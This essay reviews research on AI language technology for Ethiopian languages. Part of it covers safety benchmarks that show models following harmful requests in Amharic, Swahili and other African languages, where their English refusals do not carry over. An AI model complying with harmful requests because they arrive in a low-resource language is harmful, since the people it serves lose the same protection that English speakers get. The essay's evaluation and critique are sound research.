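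The team interprets a low share to mean that a model understands the Amharic question but does not connect it with refusal. It could also mean that the model does not understand the question. The team acknowledges that these models break Ge'ez script into many small fragments, which probably distorts the measurement. Native speakers who read the output found corrupted Amharic script, and Qwen2.5 sometimes switched to Chinese or Japanese. The clearest case of a model understanding a harmful request and still complying is Mistral's coherent answer in Swahili.

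The team also estimated how likely the models were to begin with a standard refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry", which averaged about 1% across the four languages. They conclude that the models fail to start a refusal more than 98% of the time, but that is too strong, because a model can refuse in other words or in another language. The study is good evidence that safety training in English does not reliably carry over to Amharic in small models. The authors acknowledge that it cannot show the same for large ones.

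### How much better are larger models?

AfriGuard makes it possible to compare small models with much stronger ones. Azime and colleagues had another model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, grade answers to harmless and harmful requests, scoring separately how appropriately they handled risk and how good their language was. The table gives scores out of 100 for some of the models, averaged over the ten African languages.

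| Model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Language quality, African languages | Language quality, English |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 93.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B (open) | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
| AfriqueQwen3.5 9B (open) | 55.1 | 77.4 | 46.3 | 73.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (open) | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

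The safety gap between English and the African languages is about 2 points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 44 points for Llama 3.1 8B. Nigatu's claim that safeguards work worse outside English therefore fits small open models very well but the best model in this test only slightly. Her broader claim that speakers of these languages get worse tools holds for all five models, since even GPT-5.6 Luna loses 13 points in language quality. AfriqueQwen3.5 was very good at recognizing harmful requests but is much worse at responding to them safely.

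The grader and the top model both come from OpenAI, so its scores may be biased toward that model. This would affect the ranking of models more than the gap between languages, because the same grader scored every language. Averaging over ten languages is a bigger problem for anyone interested in Ethiopia, since a model could do well in Swahili and badly in Oromo and still have a good overall score. OpenAI and Google have also released stronger models since, and separate results for each language from the newest models would be more useful to an Amharic speaker.

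### When a bad answer looks like a safe one

Many of the weaker models' answers in AfriGuard were too garbled or incomplete to help anyone. A simple test might count a nonsense answer to a harmful request as a success because it doesn't give the user what they wanted, even though the model hasn't detected the danger. The model would probably answer harmless questions with nonsense too, and it might start to give harmful answers if its Amharic improved.

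*TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in seven African languages, including Amharic. Models did not consistently give more harmful answers in these languages than in English, but the average share of off-target answers rose from about 6% to 20%. This qualifies the 2023 experiment on GPT-4's safeguards that Nigatu cites. Models also refused harmful requests less often when the requests had African content than when they were translated directly from English. That supports her objection to translated tests, although LoDNA found little such difference in Amharic.

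Automatic graders are a further source of error. Akinode and colleagues asked three native speakers per language to label a sample of answers as harmful, refused or off-target, and compared the majority label with that of GPT-4.1, their main grader. The labels matched about 80% of the time in Swahili but only 57% in Amharic. Gemini 3.5 and Anthropic's Opus 5 did somewhat better in Amharic, at 63% and 60%, but each still matched the human labels least often in that language. AfriGuard used a newer grader and had people check a sample of the grades. Even so, a small difference between two models' automatic scores in Amharic should not carry much weight.

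None of these three tests of how models answer harmful requests includes Tigrinya. In their readiness report, Azime and colleagues found that when GPT-4o was prompted in Tigrinya or Oromo, it often failed to reply in that language or switched to English. A safety test that counted every failure to answer as a refusal could rate such a model as safe in Tigrinya because it can barely use the language.

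## What does she propose, and what would it require in Ethiopia and elsewhere?

Nigatu proposes that before choosing what to measure, evaluators find out what people in a community could use a tool to do and what stops them. A safety score does not measure whether a model is useful to a Tigrinya speaker.

### Judging a tool by what people can do with it

The economist Amartya Sen has been developing the capabilities approach since the 1970s, and Nigatu and Talat apply three of its terms to language technology. A capability is something a person can do or be if they choose, and a functioning is a capability they have realized. A conversion factor is anything that affects how far a person can turn a capability into a functioning. Their example is a disability that keeps someone from using public transport. A survey that only counted buses would not show that this person can't use them.

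Capabilities and functionings can differ because people may decline what is available. Sen compares someone who is fasting with someone who is starving. Both go without food, but only the person fasting could eat. Similarly, low use of an Amharic chatbot is not a failure if people could use it well but prefer to ask a nurse.

Supporters of the capability approach disagree about who should decide which capabilities count. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum proposed a list of ten for everyone. Nigatu and Talat prefer Sen's procedural version, in which the community decides. They would first ask whether a community can use a given technology and, if not, what limits it. They would then ask what other language technologies it could use, what it needs, and which harms nobody is measuring. The community might turn out to need a better keyboard instead of a chatbot.

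In an invented example, a health chatbot answers 90 of 100 test questions correctly in Amharic, and a clinic recommends it to 100 patients. Only 40 of them have a phone with a reliable connection, and 25 of those can read and type Amharic comfortably. If each of the 25 asks one question, two or three will probably get a wrong answer and have no easy way to tell. Searching for a second opinion in Amharic might not help, because few of the health videos Nigatu's team examined cited any sources. Raising the benchmark score from 90 to 95 would give about one more patient a correct answer. A nurse who used the chatbot on patients' behalf could reach the other 75 and catch some of the mistakes.

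Nigatu and Talat do not explain how to turn a community's answers into a test. If every community chose its own criteria, nobody could compare the results across languages, and such comparisons exposed the large safety gap in Llama 3.1 8B. Evaluators could run a common test for comparison and add local tests for what it misses, an approach the paper does not rule out.

It is also unclear who speaks for a community. Chenai Chair, who leads the Masakhane African Languages Hub, told the AI Now Institute (2026) that younger people may want to record their language as a link to their family while their elders say "absolutely not". In some places patriarchal norms keep women from taking part, and a chief or village headman has to approve the work. An evaluator who asks "the community" may therefore hear mainly from the headman. Chair says she doesn't know who owns a language. She wants state-recognized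 language councils to take part, and she thinks project teams should record and accept any refusal.

Disagreement can also improve an evaluation. allAfrica's *Ethiopia*, a report on a study of social media moderation during the Tigray war of 2020–2022, describes annotators who disagreed about a post and, by discussing why, learned more about what one of its words meant. A majority vote would have hidden the disagreement. The commercial moderators whom the researchers interviewed were kept from raising disagreements by their employers' hierarchies and inflexible platform policies.

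### What stopped people from writing for Wikipedia

Six months before the capabilities paper, Nigatu, Canny and Chasins (2024) published *Low-resourced Languages and Online Knowledge Repositories*, which shows how conversion factors work in practice. In principle, anyone can write for Wikipedia in Amharic, Afan Oromo or Tigrinya, and the study investigated why so few people do. English Wikipedia had 6.6 million articles, compared with 15,190 in Amharic, 1,258 in Afan Oromo and 257 in Tigrinya. Even the Amharic count overstates how much content there is, since thousands of those articles are stubs about years in the Gregorian calendar, often two or three for the same year. The main page linked to an article about the Big Mac, although Ethiopia has no McDonald's. Amharic had seven active editors, Afan Oromo had two and Tigrinya had none.

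The researchers first analyzed all 86 discussion threads on the forums of the three Wikipedias, the oldest from 2005. One Amharic contributor pointed out that there were 182 ways to write the name and title of Emperor Haile Selassie, so a search could easily miss an existing article. An Afan Oromo contributor wrote articles and later found the same topics under other spellings. Some Amharic contributors wanted to standardize spellings, but another objected that the language would lose some of its character.

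A dispute about fonts gives modest support to Nigatu's claim that it matters who does the work. Amharic contributors complained that the default font looked too heavy. The designer, who could not read Amharic, thought they were asking about a bold version, and it took several rounds of messages to clear this up.

In the second part of the study, Nigatu watched 14 people over video calls as they tried to write an article. Ten had never contributed to Wikipedia. Some used machine translation to save effort, but it made errors that they had to find and correct. When one woman translated an English article about Gumaa, an Oromo way of resolving conflict after a homicide, the output described Gumaa as a "killing institution". In an article about Sinqee, an Oromo women's organization, the software used "father" where Oromo speakers say "mother". A third translation changed a Muslim ruler's marriage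 to another man's daughter into a marriage to his own daughter.

Typing was also slow, because one Ge'ez letter can take three keystrokes on a Latin keyboard. Some participants had to type a space between two letters and then delete it, because the software would otherwise merge them, and this caused spelling mistakes.

A Tigrinya teacher had the worst session. His keyboard software would not work on Wikipedia, and restarting his computer took half an hour. Wikipedia then blocked him from editing because he was using a virtual private network (VPN), which routes traffic through another server. When he turned the VPN off, he lost his internet connection. He wrote the article in Microsoft Word but could not get it onto the site. Wikipedia blocked four other participants for the same reason. People in Ethiopia were using VPNs to reach services such as Telegram that their internet provider had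 blocked, and only one of the five stayed online after switching the VPN off.

A better translation model would have helped with Gumaa and Sinqee but not with the keyboard or the VPN. It also would not have helped the history professor whose article English Wikipedia reviewers once rejected because they could not read its Amharic sources.

The study did not time how long each problem took, and it had no comparison group of English speakers. Wikipedia's editing tools confuse many beginners, as Nigatu and colleagues acknowledge, and the VPN block would also have stopped Ethiopians who were writing in English. The study provides good evidence that these obstacles exist, but it does not separate the effects of language, inexperience and politics. The obstacles matter beyond Wikipedia because developers train language models on its text.

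Nigatu and her co-authors also tried to avoid the "parachute" research she criticizes. They paid participants either $25 an hour or 1,000 birr in phone credit, depending on where the participants lived. They later published a summary, *Understanding Challenges in Contributing to Wikipedia in Amharic, Tigrinya, and Afan Oromo*, in all three languages.

### More data or better data?

Participants in the Wikipedia study noticed that translation software tended to use masculine forms even when a neutral one was available. *Gender Bias Evaluation in Machine Translation for Amharic, Tigrigna, and Afaan Oromoo*, by Sewunetie, Tonja and colleagues, including Nigatu, introduced a benchmark for studying this kind of bias. In a later audit, Nigatu, Mamo and colleagues looked for its source in the datasets researchers use to train and test translation systems for the three languages.

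They examined people's names, the grammatical gender of verbs and stereotypical depictions, and found a large skew toward men. They also found toxic depictions of women, which were more prominent in the language with the most data. Much of the training text was political or religious, whereas the benchmarks focused on news, health and sports. A system could therefore learn a bias from religious text that a test based on sports reports would not reveal.

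The audit is right that quantity does not guarantee quality, but three languages are too few to show that larger datasets are usually worse. A small, carefully checked dataset could still leave a system without the Tigrinya word for "antibiotics". The practical advice is to check data for harmful content before developers build on it. On her homepage, Nigatu describes a one-year project to build gender-aware translation tools for Ethiopian languages with four women students at the Addis Ababa Institute of Technology.

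New datasets can also do political damage. Chair told the AI Now Institute that the rush to build them may heighten tensions in countries that favor some languages over others, and may make it easier for states and companies to monitor people. Both risks are realistic in Ethiopia. Amharic is the federal working language, but Afan Oromo has the most first-language speakers, so a project that covers one before the other could appear to take sides. Speech recognition that lets farmers ask questions in Afan Oromo could also be used to transcribe tapped phone calls.

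One response is to let communities keep ownership of their data and license it on their own terms. *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation* (Marivate, 2026) lists several such schemes, including the Nwulite Obodo Open Data License. A license may restrain a company that worries about lawsuits but is unlikely to stop a security service. The surveillance objection applies much less to evaluation than to collecting training data, because a few hundred test questions are of little use for monitoring anyone.

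### Are there enough people to do the testing?

Marivate, a computer scientist at the University of Pretoria, argues that developers can now build models faster than qualified people can evaluate them. Judging whether a chatbot's answer is safe and culturally appropriate takes much more than being able to read the language. By his count, fewer than 80 of Africa's 2,144 languages appear in any NLP benchmark, and regional language models together serve only 20. If each language needed three native speakers to check answers, as in TukaBench, covering all 2,144 would take more than 6,400 people. Even for Tigrinya, which has millions of speakers, *Low-Resource English-Tigrinya MT* (2025) describes the cost of preparing translation data as prohibitive and the commercial incentives as limited.

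At the end of the YouTube study, Nigatu called for in-depth research on specific groups and warned against generalizing too quickly from one language to another. By that standard, much of the work would have to be repeated for each new language.

Marivate surveys several ways to get more from the available evaluators. One is item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. It uses earlier results to estimate each question's difficulty and how well the question separates strong systems from weak ones, so evaluators can drop questions that add little. Another is active learning, in which software picks the most informative examples for a person to label next. Both methods need some results to start from, and a new language may have few. Borrowing the estimates from English would bring back the problem Nigatu wants to solve. Using a language model as the judge is even cheaper,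 but TukaBench found such judges unreliable in Amharic.

Chair proposes pooling existing work. Governments sometimes tell her hub that they lack the capacity to build language data, and the hub can point them to Masakhane members who are already building it in their country.

The cost objection is much weaker if whoever offers the product has the duty to test it. A company that launches a chatbot in Amharic, Afan Oromo and Tigrinya would have to test it only in those three languages, not in the other 2,141. Languages that no company wants to serve would still depend on public or charitable money.

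### What should platforms and governments do?

After the YouTube study, Nigatu and her co-author recommended that platforms recognize and account for their limitations in low-resourced languages. They also suggested that governments set up oversight agencies to make platforms disclose how their policies account for the languages of the countries where they operate.

The World Bank's advice to Ethiopia is somewhat different. Whitehead (2026), in *World Bank Tells Ethiopia to Adopt and Adapt AI*, reports that the Bank wants the country to adopt and adapt AI before pursuing frontier ambitions, and points to weak digital infrastructure and a shortage of skills. This advice fits Nigatu's view if adapting a system includes testing it with the people who will use it. Otherwise it comes close to the blind adoption that she and Talat warn against.

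Foreign platforms already operate in Ethiopia, regardless of the government's plans. Global Voices' *Africa has 2,000 languages. AI content moderation knows fewer than 20* (2026) describes how false claims that Ethiopian troops had seized Eritrea's Red Sea port spread widely on Facebook before fact-checkers debunked them. The article says moderation software also removes harmless posts, so a platform that simply made its filters stricter could silence more of the people it meant to protect.

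*How Tech Platforms Fail to Protect Societies in Conflict Regions*, a DAIR researcher's article published by Data & Society, calls for detailed annual reports like those that platforms publish for the European Union, and for moderators who between them know a language's different dialects. Tech Policy Press' *What a New Study Reveals About Content Moderation in Tigray* reports that, because of staff shortages, moderators often worked with languages or dialects they did not know, so disclosing the number of moderators for each language would not be enough. It would be more informative to have native speakers review a random sample of decisions in each language and to publish the error rate.

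Giving governments more power over platforms is risky. De Gregorio and Stremlau note in *Inequalities and content moderation* that critics see many African governments' proposed laws on harmful content as threats to free expression. An agency that could only demand figures would be much less dangerous than one that could order posts removed, though a government might later expand the agency's powers. Nigatu and her co-author also mention the African Union. A rule shared by its member states might work better than a national one, because a company that earns little in Ethiopia could ignore a rule that applied only there.

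A platform that takes its limitations seriously may withdraw a tool that some people find useful. Under Wikipedia's guideline, an unedited machine translation left as an article is "worse than nothing". But participants in Nigatu's study also used translation software to recall a forgotten word or check a spelling, which is much safer than relying on it for medical instructions.

Nigatu and colleagues reject leaving communities behind "under the guise of protecting them". They want communities to decide for themselves whether to put their knowledge online, without poor design forcing the choice. By the same principle, a Tigrinya-speaking patient with no interpreter would get to choose between an English discharge note and a machine translation. The patient would need to know how often the translations are wrong, and the hospital could explain that in a short recording by a Tigrinya speaker.
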